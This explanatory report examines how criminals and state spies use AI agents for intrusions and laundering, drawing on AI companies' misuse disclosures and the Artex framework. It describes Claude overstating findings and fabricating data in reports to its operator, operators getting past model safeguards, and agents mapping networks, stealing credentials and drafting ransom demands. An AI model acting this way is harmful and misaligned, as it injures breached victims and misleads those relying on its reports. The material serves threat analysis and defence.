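# Criminal use of AI agents in cyberattacks and money laundering

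## How an AI agent works, and the stages of an attack and of money laundering

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter or disable a computer system against its owner's will. Criminals mostly do this for money. They steal data and sell it, lock up files and demand a ransom, or take cryptocurrency directly. For decades people ran these attacks by hand, using programs that each did one narrow job. By late 2025 some attackers had handed part of the work to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. A person, called the operator, sets the goal and supervises, sometimes very lightly.

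There is dispute over how much of an attack such agents run on their own, and over their uplift, meaning how much better an attacker does with AI than with ordinary tools, given the same time and skill. Another open question is whether criminals also use agents to launder the proceeds. The public evidence comes from sources with different limits. An AI company sees its customers' requests but seldom the victim's network, while an investigator at the victim sees the damage but often not the model behind it. In laboratory tests, researchers record every step, but only in a simulated network. Understanding this evidence requires some knowledge of how agents work and of what attackers and launderers do at each stage.

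### From chatbot to agent

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. A chatbot shows that text to a person, and nothing further happens until the person acts on it.

An agent needs additional software around the model, called a framework, harness or scaffold, which gives the model a list of tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a database. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the framework runs that tool and returns the result to the model as new text. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes a definition from Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude: "Agents are models using tools in a loop."

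Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a model filing a user's receipts from a business trip. The model plans to read each receipt photograph, extract the amount and vendor, choose a category and submit the claim, then calls the tools in that order. When the company's expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit, which the plan did not cover, the model requests permission to look up the expense policy, reads it, revises the plan and continues. With other tools and another goal, a model can use the same loop of planning, acting and revising to search a network for weaknesses.

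Long jobs also need memory, because they produce more text than a model can take in at once. The framework therefore condenses older results into summaries, or stores notes outside the model and fetches them later. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) counts this among the framework's basic jobs, along with resuming work after a break. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, describes how summaries can silently drop limits that the user set at the start. The survey also reports that the same model completes longer tasks inside a better framework. An attacker can therefore get a more capable agent without a better model, by improving the software around one that anybody can rent or download. Attackers do build such frameworks, and one of them, Artex, is known from its operators' own records.

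Several agents can share a job. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at the National Research Council of Canada and the University of Windsor to test agents in an isolated network. One part plans and keeps the memory, another carries out the plan on the network, and a judge checks the result against a stated test of success before the planner moves on. Within a run, the planner and the judge use the same language model with different instructions, so "a team of agents" may be one model in several roles.

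A script, meaning a fixed list of commands, also runs without a human, but it cannot adapt to the unforeseen. If a server sends a reply the programmer did not expect, the script stops or carries on incorrectly. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to AI for security work, reserves the word "autonomy" for systems that adapt to situations nobody programmed, and calls the rest automation. The distinction is useful but not very sharp, since agents often write and run scripts. Automatic hacking began before language models. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which programs found and exploited software flaws without human help. Language models let the same agent read and make some use of material as varied as an error message, a price list and an employee's e-mail.

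### The stages of an intrusion

The usual terms for describing cyberattacks come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It groups attackers' actions by goal into 15 "tactics". Five broader stages are enough for most purposes.

In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information about the target to plan the attack. The attacker then looks for a flaw that could allow entry, such as a programming mistake, a careless setting or an employee who can be persuaded to reveal a password. Entry gives the attacker a foothold in the network, often on an unimportant machine. The attacker then spreads to more important machines by mapping the network, collecting credentials (passwords, keys and tokens that give access) and gaining wider permissions. The attacker profits in the last stage, theft or extortion, by copying data out or by making systems unusable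 and demanding payment. Throughout the attack, the attacker also hides from defenders and keeps remote control of the captured machines, which ATT&CK classifies as separate tactics.

Attackers move back and forth between these stages. Someone who gets stuck while spreading through a network goes back to reconnaissance, this time from the inside. Attackers choose what to try next based on what the last attempt revealed, which is hard to do with a fixed script.

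A catalogue of techniques records what an attacker did, but not whether a person or a model chose it. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) found this limitation in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* when they sorted misuse of Anthropic's models by ATT&CK category. The most dangerous operation in their data used about as many techniques as each of dozens of moderately dangerous ones. It differed in that an agent chained its techniques together, which ATT&CK had no entry for. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) list new techniques that involve AI in the October edition, as well as an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

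### The stages of money laundering

Money laundering hides the criminal origin of money so that its holder can spend it. The United Nations Development Programme's *Anti Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Policy* describes the three usual stages. Placement brings the proceeds into the financial system. Layering moves them through many transactions to make them hard to trace. In the final stage, the money returns to the ordinary economy with an apparently lawful source. The Central Bank of Samoa's *About ML* gives the example of a launderer who buys a house and later sells it.

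Cryptocurrency changes the first and last stages of this sequence. A ransom paid in bitcoin is already in the system where the layering will take place, so little placement is needed. The sequence ends with cash-out, in which launderers exchange the cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods.

A blockchain is a public ledger of payments, with copies on many computers and no bank in charge. Payments move between addresses that carry no names. A wallet consists of the keys to an address, and whoever has the keys can spend the funds there. With a custodial wallet, a company keeps the keys for its customer. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, note that one person can create many addresses, but that anyone can see the amount and the addresses of every transaction. A launderer therefore has to break a public trail. A mixer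 pools many users' cryptocurrency and pays it out again, which obscures who paid whom. A bridge moves value from one blockchain to another, usually by locking coins on one and releasing an equivalent on the other, so an investigator must then follow the money in a different ledger.

Authorities have their best chance to intervene where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money, because exchanges there must usually check their customers' identities. Nobody can freeze bitcoin on the blockchain itself, but the issuers of some stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of a currency, can block an address. Marino and Juels's claim that nobody can freeze funds on the blockchain is therefore too strong.

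AI agents already use cryptocurrency wallets for lawful purposes. In 2024, the American exchange Coinbase announced a transaction between AI agents, and it offers a toolkit that lets an agent create wallets and transfer tokens. Agents are therefore technically capable of moving illicit funds. Launderers do not necessarily need one, however, because an ordinary script can split a sum and pass it through hundreds of addresses, so rapid, intricate movement of money is poor evidence that a language model was involved.

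### A scale of autonomy

Attacks reported as "AI-run" vary widely in autonomy, which here means how much of an operation runs without a human decision. Three levels of autonomy are enough to distinguish most cases.

| Position | What the model does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Answers questions; writes text or code | Chooses every step and carries it out |
| Assistant | Runs tools and returns the results | Sets each task or approves each action |
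| Goal-driven agent | Plans, acts and revises its own plan | Sets a goal and perhaps some limits, then watches or leaves |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a finer scale of five levels, from a user who does all the long-term planning to one who only observes. Its main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable model has little autonomy if its framework makes it ask before every action, and a weak model can run unattended and still fail at its task. A high level of autonomy is therefore not evidence that an attack worked.

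Most of the confusion is about the boundary between an assistant and a goal-driven agent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) distinguishes them by the person's role. A person approves each action an assistant takes, but sets limits for a goal-driven agent in advance and then supervises it. People call both "human oversight." Anthropic's coding product allows something in between, where the user can approve a whole plan at once and step in later if something looks wrong.

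Real operations move along the scale as they proceed. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, the operator gave strategic direction, while Claude explored the victims' networks and chose what to probe next without waiting for instructions. According to Guru and colleagues, a human directed the final extraction of data. By that account, Claude acted as a goal-driven agent for long stretches and as an assistant during the theft. A single label for the whole campaign would hide which decision the operator kept.

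Published figures on autonomy need the same care. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) places 39 of 47 offensive research systems at Level 3 of its scale, where agents largely work without human approval. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which adapts the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, puts most real systems in the middle and treats full autonomy as an aspiration. The two papers use different scales and rate different kinds of systems. Researchers build systems to test how much an agent can do alone, whereas an attacker who wants results may prefer to help the agent, with some reason. In the tests by Mamun and colleagues, agents that followed an expert's plan completed more tasks than agents that made their own, although failures remained frequent in every mode.

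How much an AI helps an attacker, called uplift, is different from how independently the AI acts. An AI adviser might help a beginner more than a goal-driven agent helps an expert. Only comparisons of attackers with and without AI can show whether it does.

### Why long operations fail

An agent that is very reliable at each step of an intrusion can still fail more often than it succeeds. If an intrusion takes 20 steps, all of which must work, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, its chance of completing the intrusion is about 36% (0.95^20).

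If an agent has a 5% chance of failing at each step but can retry a failed step once, both attempts fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the agent completes all 20 steps about 95% of the time, compared with about 36% without retries.

This result looks optimistic because it assumes that the agent notices every failed attempt and that the second attempt is independent of the first, so it has the same 95% chance of success. Let *d* be the share of failures the agent notices and *r* the chance that a retry works. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × *d* × *r*, which gives the following results over 20 steps.

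| Failures noticed (*d*) | Retries that work (*r*) | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 36% |
| Half | 50% | 47% |
| Half | 95% | 59% |
| All | 50% | 60% |
| All | 95% | 95% |

A false success occurs when an agent mistakenly reports that a step has worked. It is worse than a failure the agent notices, because the agent has no reason to retry and bases its next steps on something that never happened. If every failure is a false success, retries don't help and the chance of success falls back to 36%.

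False success is common in some settings and rare in others. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what agents claimed at the end of simulated customer-service jobs with the actual state of the database. In the airline and retail jobs, 45–48% of failures were false successes. In the telephone-support jobs, where a simulated customer could check the result, the share was 3%. In a set of coding agents running on older models, it was 75.8%. These rates describe whole tasks, so they cannot be used directly as values of *d* in the table, but they suggest that half is a reasonable guess for an agent that nobody checks.

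An intrusion probably resembles both the airline desk and the telephone support, depending on the step. The agent finds out at once whether a password opens an account, but whether a copied file contains anything of value is much less obvious. Using a second model as judge does not automatically solve the problem. No judge that Advani tried on the customer-service jobs scored above 0.65, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the judges took confident closing language as a sign of completion. The judge in the Canadian system seems to have done better. The researchers gave it an explicit test of success for each step, and their manual review of the runs with expert plans supported its verdicts.

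The assumption that retries are independent is shakier. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents responded in some way in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but no response fully removed the underlying mistake. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, and ran into the same problem again. The study explains how retries go wrong but doesn't show how often, because it included only failed runs and so excluded any retry that rescued a task. The tasks were questions and programming problems, and an AI model annotated the runs with no check on whether humans agreed.

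For reasons like these, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) advises against multiplying the reliabilities of a system's parts unless there is support for treating the parts as independent. Chen and colleagues call simple multiplication only a "useful null model". They discuss a simulation in which agents ran a vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of confusion and rarely recovered. This pattern differs from the smooth decline with each extra step that simple multiplication implies.

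Still, the simple model explains why evidence about agents becomes outdated so quickly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate. If the steps are independent and errors are not corrected, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing about 14 steps. At 99% accuracy this rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. An improvement that barely shows in a single-step test can therefore determine whether an agent completes an intrusion. The same paper finds that real models' accuracy does not stay constant through a task, so these lengths are only illustrative. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also warns that a more capable model is not automatically more reliable.

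In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, still judged that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without humans. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* attributes this to agents issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of where they were in the operation, and failing to recover from simple errors. That finding is dated and concerns earlier models. A criminal also may not need much reliability. Someone who tries a hundred similar targets with a 36% chance at each can expect to get into 36 of them. For that attacker, the failures matter mainly if they cost money or alert the defenders.

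### Lawful testers and state spies

Much of the software used in these attacks also has lawful users. In penetration testing, a specialist attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Larger exercises, known as red teaming, imitate the methods of real attackers to see whether the defenders notice and how they respond. Such tests are of little use unless they imitate real attacks well, so testers scan networks, try passwords and run exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) just as criminals do, often with the same free programs. The difference is that testers have the owner's permission, which is set out in a contract and not in the software.

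The operator in the 2025 espionage campaign connected Claude to ordinary open-source testing tools and did not need new ones. Because security testers use the same tools, finding one on a server proves little about who put it there, and an AI company often cannot tell from a single request whether a customer is breaking in or doing authorised testing. Stricter refusals would therefore hinder many defenders as well as some criminals. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic blocks some activities outright on its most capable models, including ransomware development, and handles riskier work that defenders also need through a verification programme.

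That campaign was also espionage rather than ordinary crime. Spies want information and can wait for it, and they usually demand no ransom and have no proceeds to launder. The case is still relevant here because spies and criminals go through the same stages up to the theft, and because it is among the best-documented examples of an agent at work inside real networks. It is good evidence of what an agent can do in capable hands, but much weaker evidence of what a typical criminal gets out of one, since a state can fund skilled people and long preparation, and can be more patient than most criminals. North Korea's hackers work for a government but also steal cryptocurrency on a very large scale, which they then have to launder.

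## What AI companies report about misuse of their own models

When an agent's model runs on its maker's computers, as Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini do, the maker can record much of an intrusion, including the operator's instructions, the model's replies, each tool the model called and what it returned. The maker also knows which account sent the requests, and when and how fast they came. Few other sources show so directly which choices the model made and which the operator made.

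A provider's records cover only what passes through its own models. They leave out commands the operator types without the model, negotiations with the victim in which the model plays no part, and any use of other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, so each company may see only part of it. Only the attacker sees what an open-weight model does on the attacker's own machine.

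Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic warns that the cases in its latest collection "aren't typical misuse". Its broader but less detailed sample covers the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of those accounts used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. The sample contains only users Anthropic caught, so it cannot show how many attackers use Claude or how many go undetected.

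### The extortion campaign disclosed in August 2025

In the first of Anthropic's two best-known cases, a criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and extort money from its owners. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

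The criminal gave Claude a standing file of preferred methods. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses and sorted the results by country. During live intrusions, it mapped networks, identified important servers and collected credentials. It also wrote malware and helped disguise it. It extracted and organised the stolen data, including bank details, patient records and a defence contractor's export-controlled documents.

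In the last stage, the criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of locking the victims' files, the usual ransomware method. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. It drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation with selling the data or blackmailing individuals named in it, and wrote each victim a ransom note with a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, though Anthropic mentions demands above $500,000 elsewhere in the same document.

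Anthropic names no victim and does not say how much money was paid, and the ransom notes it published are simulations. This is partly because it could see Claude write a demand but not the victim's reply, which went to an email address.

Anthropic has given two descriptions of how independently Claude acted in this campaign. In August it wrote that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as how to enter a network and which data to take. In November, when comparing the campaign with a more autonomous case, it wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". These descriptions can both be true if the criminal set each task and Claude worked out how to do it. Claude's role would then fall between that of an assistant and that of a goal-driven agent.

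### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

The more autonomous case was an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

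The operator entered a target, and a purpose-built framework divided the work among several instances of Claude and tracked their progress. Claude mapped the systems of several targets at once, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested exploits. It then reported back and stopped until the operator approved the next step. After approval, Claude broke in, collected credentials and tried them on other systems to find where each one worked. At one technology company, it searched the databases, extracted records and sorted them by their intelligence value. It also kept written notes so that another operator could take over or the work could resume after a break.

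Between these stretches, people chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to spread further, and decided which data to take and keep. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent only two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, a database theft, Claude spent two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

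According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" in its reports to its operator. Some of the credentials it claimed to have obtained did not work, and some of the discoveries it called critical were public information. The operator therefore had to check every claimed result. Anthropic does not say how often these errors occurred, which would help to show how much of the human work was supervising Claude and how much was correcting its errors.

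In both campaigns the operators evaded Claude's safeguards for a time.

### How much of the work did the AI do?

Anthropic's most quoted finding about the espionage campaign is that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic inferred this share from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no person could have approved one at a time. Anthropic first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second in its summary and corrected it the next day. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, so Anthropic concluded that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a human reader.

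The speed rules out a person behind each step, but it does not show that Claude chose each step, because the framework, which people had written, also managed the transitions between phases. The data volumes are weaker evidence, since a model that summarizes a long file for a human reader also takes in a lot and writes little.

The group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, which Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, cited as a hint of its origin in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The hours also suggest that Claude soon reached a point where it had to wait for a person, or that the operators did not want to leave it running unsupervised. An agent that needed no human input could have kept working overnight.

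The larger problem with the "80 to 90%" figure is that Anthropic is unclear about what it is a percentage of. The full report applies it to tactical work, while the summary applies it to the whole campaign. Anthropic also does not specify whether it counted requests, tasks or hours, which give different answers. Claude's share of the clock time in the two worked examples was between 86% and 99%. People made all of the critical decisions, so Claude's share by that measure was zero.

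Claude's share of the work also depends on whether one counts building the framework, which people did and which Klein called the hardest part of the entire system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude worked ten hours and the operator one hour on each of 30 targets. Claude's share of the hours is then 300 out of 330, or 91%. If people had first spent 300 hours building the framework, the share falls to 48%. If they use the same framework against 300 targets instead of 30, it rises to 83%. The share in one campaign is therefore weak evidence about the share in the next. An attacker who downloads a ready-made framework also skips most of the human work.

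None of these percentages measures uplift. Responding to the disclosure, Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had truly accelerated, which ones standard tools could have done, or how often people had to step in. Klein, who had seen the logs, estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten, but he gave no method for the estimate. He also conceded that "you still need a human operator."

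### Objections to the source

Many security specialists distrusted the whole November disclosure. The most common complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that let other organisations check their own systems for the same attacker. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told his followers that the report contained nothing they could act on and that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, made the same complaint and noted that government agencies include such traces in their reports. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

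That reply helps some defenders but does little for outsiders who want to judge the claim. Indicators would not have settled the argument about autonomy anyway, because a server's address can confirm that an intrusion happened but cannot show whether a model or a person carried it out. Showing that requires the logs, which the security executive Dan Tentler asked to see, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

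Other critics attacked Anthropic's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card calling the disclosure "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused its promoters of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would shut out open-weight models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* describes a precedent from 2024, when Anthropic's security chief had to retreat from a claim about Claude's skill at finding flaws after an outside researcher showed that the model had apparently invented both the flaw and its fix.

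Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it sells AI for defence and the same report argues that defenders need models like Claude. LeCun also had an interest, since his employer had released open-weight models. But the disclosure is also embarrassing for Anthropic, which admitted that its own product broke into companies and government agencies and then gave its users misleading accounts of the results. Anthropic's interest justifies discounting words like "unprecedented", but it is a poor reason to doubt that the intrusions took place.

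Murray added that Claude Code would have had to work more reliably than it usually does, and suggested that its unreliability might explain why the attackers succeeded against only a few targets. That may be right, but nobody has published the success rate of a comparable human team against 30 well-defended organisations, and it may not be high either.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model that its maker watches closely, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. That explanation is less necessary now, because Anthropic has since caught Russian spies, French-speaking criminals and Chinese students using Claude, and most of them had no obvious reason to send the US government a message.

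### Whether later cases bear the claim out

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic claims that the operating model of the espionage campaign has "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". Five of the report's cases are most relevant here.

| Operator | Reported scale | What agents did |
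|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment | Data from about 200 customers of one breached software company | Nearly all the work in a theft that also took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
| A Russian-speaking criminal who had earlier attacked hotel-booking platforms | About 30 AI companies attacked in some four days | Tested websites for flaws and exploited them without supervision |
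| One French-speaking political activist | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | Reconnaissance, review of code and checking of findings |
| Russian spies | More than 20 organisations targeted | Ran phishing, and rebuilt malware when security products detected it |
| A Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched for unknown software flaws while the group was away |

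One affiliate of ShinyHunters took about three hours to get from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. The operators often did not understand the network they were in. They set a general goal, such as finding customer data, and left the details to the AI. The activist succeeded against a third of all targets, well above the "handful" out of 30 in 2025, although political parties and small media outlets are presumably easier targets than technology companies and governments.

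These cases answer part of the criticism. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the groups, so other organisations can search their own records for them. The cases also involve unrelated people with different motives, which makes it hard to dismiss the 2025 campaign as a one-off by an exceptionally skilled team. The operations went further in at least one respect, because the group that included undergraduates kept research and intelligence collection running on a schedule with nobody present, whereas the previous year's activity had followed nine-to-six working hours.

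The claim that AI did "nearly all of the work" does not confirm the 80 to 90% figure. In both cases, Anthropic does not specify the total against which it measured AI's share, and the evidence comes from its own logs. There is little outside confirmation. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat researchers published a report on a method the Russian spies used to deliver malware to hotel guests. The report supports the account of the intrusions, but Anthropic does not cite it as evidence of AI's role. Much of the press coverage, such as CyberScoop's article on how AI has erased the skill advantage of state hackers, repeats Anthropic's findings without adding separate evidence.

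According to Anthropic, humans still made "the decisions that matter most to them": whom to attack, how to make money from the results, and whether the results were any good. The company distinguishes how autonomous an operation was from how much harm it did, and notes that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious breaches. It also found no techniques that were new to defenders. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* fairly summarizes the findings as cheaper attacks rather than new kinds of attack.

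Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable model families, and attributes this to their stronger safeguards. All the cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The finding is encouraging if the company's detection works as well on the stronger models as on the weaker ones, which outsiders cannot check.

### What Google and OpenAI saw

Google is better placed than Anthropic to observe attacks, because it also tracks attackers through other services and investigates breaches for clients. The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a group that used Gemini to look for particular e-mail addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the same group send phishing messages to all those accounts, in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. Public evidence rarely links a prompt to a real attack in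 this way.

Google reported that attackers at that time mostly used Gemini as an adviser. State-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia used it to research targets, polish phishing messages, translate, and fix code. One Chinese group consulted it several days a week, and Gemini refused the requests that broke its rules. Google judged that no state group had yet gained "breakthrough capabilities", and described attackers as only beginning to take an interest in agents. Three months before Google's report, Anthropic had announced that its own model had been used in a largely autonomous campaign. The two accounts give very different impressions of what was normal, but they are compatible, since Google's covers the last quarter of 2025 and a single determined group can choose one company's model over another's.

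In the May 2026 edition of its report, Google said that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them, a volume that suggests automation. A group with suspected links to China had used agent tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. Google also examined PromptSpy, a malicious Android program that sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen and carries out the taps and swipes Gemini returns, without a person choosing each step. Attackers still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting. The report also describes a zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI, though not with Gemini.

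Google's later editions mention autonomy in their titles. In November 2026, Google described attackers as increasingly moving "beyond basic prompting" to autonomous frameworks with several agents. According to CyberInsider, the September edition draws on investigations at breached organisations and Google's tracking of particular groups as well as Gemini's logs, so a case in it may not involve Gemini. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, assumes that every attacker uses AI, a claim not based on a count. Google also sells AI security, and it released the November findings alongside *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post that promotes its own product.

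OpenAI's disclosures are the least dramatic of the three. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024, and that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" without gaining new offensive abilities. In October 2025, OpenAI described banning accounts apparently tied to Russian-speaking criminal groups, whose users had developed malware and tools for stealing credentials with ChatGPT. *Cyber Operation* (2025) explains that OpenAI linked the accounts to the groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in the groups' Telegram channel.

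OpenAI's 2026 reports tend to cover the deception of people. The case studies in its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), are mostly scams and covert influence campaigns. The people behind one operation in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage activity across several social media platforms. This is AI-assisted automation, which is far more limited than an agent acting on its own inside a network.

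Anthropic describes far more agent-run intrusions than OpenAI does. Attackers may prefer Claude Code for this work, Anthropic may search harder for such intrusions, or the companies may choose different cases to publish. Their reports don't show which of these explains the difference, so the absence of agent-run intrusions from a company's reports is weak evidence that nobody uses its models for them.

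### Account bans and stolen access

All three companies respond to misuse mainly by closing accounts, and they use what they learn to improve detection. After the extortion campaign, Anthropic began building an automated detector for similar activity and gave technical indicators to partners. In the espionage case, it spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations where appropriate.

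Banning an attacker's account does not remove the attacker from networks they have breached. In the espionage case, evidence suggests that the group had already passed its access at some victims to other teams for longer-term spying. Closing the Claude accounts would have left that access in place until the victims found it, so the notifications may have mattered more than the bans.

Attackers also come back. In October 2025 OpenAI reported the return of a probably Russian influence operation it had previously disrupted. By May 2026 Google had seen Chinese groups try to automate account registration and pool many accounts behind one service, so that losing any one account would matter little. The number of accounts a company closes is therefore a poor measure of how many attackers it has stopped.

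Others use other people's accounts. Software connects to a commercial model with an API key, a credential that identifies the customer and determines who pays. Customers sometimes leave these keys exposed in public code or in apps, and criminals search for them constantly. They also steal keys with malware or find them while breaking into a company for other reasons. According to Anthropic's September report, brokers buy the stolen keys and supply fraudulent resellers, who offer cheap access to Claude and replace each key when it stops working.

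The customers of these resellers are not always criminals, and some become victims themselves. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted Claude access, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole their real Anthropic credentials for sale to other resellers. The criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

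Some intruders steal computing power as well as credentials. SecurityBrief describes a case from Google's September report in which an intruder in a company's cloud account switched on its AI services and requested more graphics hardware to run unauthorised AI work at the victim's expense.

Stolen access makes bans less effective and providers' logs weaker as evidence, because the activity appears under a legitimate customer's name. Affiliates of ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. In such cases the company can still read what the model did, but the account details point to the wrong person, and closing the account cuts off the customer whose key was stolen.

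## Artex: an attack framework seen through its operators' own records

The framework around a model can hold a fuller record of an attack than the model's maker has, because it receives every goal the operator types and every reply from every connected model. In autumn 2026, security researchers read ten such records that attackers had left open on the internet. All ten came from Artex, a framework whose developer had published it for lawful security testing.

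### From testing tool to criminal tool

The developer, who used the name Autumn-27, released Artex in July 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, names the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Anybody could download the code. Within ten weeks, an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had starred the project, which is much like bookmarking it.

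The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, is the main official description of Artex. An operator writes a goal in ordinary language, and Artex turns it into commands that several specialised AI agents carry out, with little human input after that. Artex has no language model of its own, so the operator connects it to an outside one, such as the American models Claude and GPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek.

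The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) explains that Artex runs on the attacker's server, so investigators will not find a copy on a victim's machine. They have to recognise it from how an attack unfolds or find the server, which makes it harder to be confident that a particular break-in involved Artex.

Attackers took up the framework quickly. The FBI says they were using it by August, and lists targets in ten industries, including finance, healthcare, defence and government. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions. The security company CrowdStrike linked those attacks to Artex on 7 October. The next day the developer removed the code from GitHub, but many people already had copies. The developer wrote that malicious users had abused the framework, and denied responsibility for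 their crimes.

### Ten open databases

An operator controls Artex through a console, a web page on the operator's own server. Many operators leave their consoles reachable from the internet, so outsiders can find and count the consoles. *Inside ARTEX* (2026), by the security company Check Point, reports 2,557 systems that were hosting a console or had previously hosted one, including 1,608 that were live at the time. The count does not include consoles behind firewalls or on private networks. A configuration mistake left the entire database open on ten of the systems.

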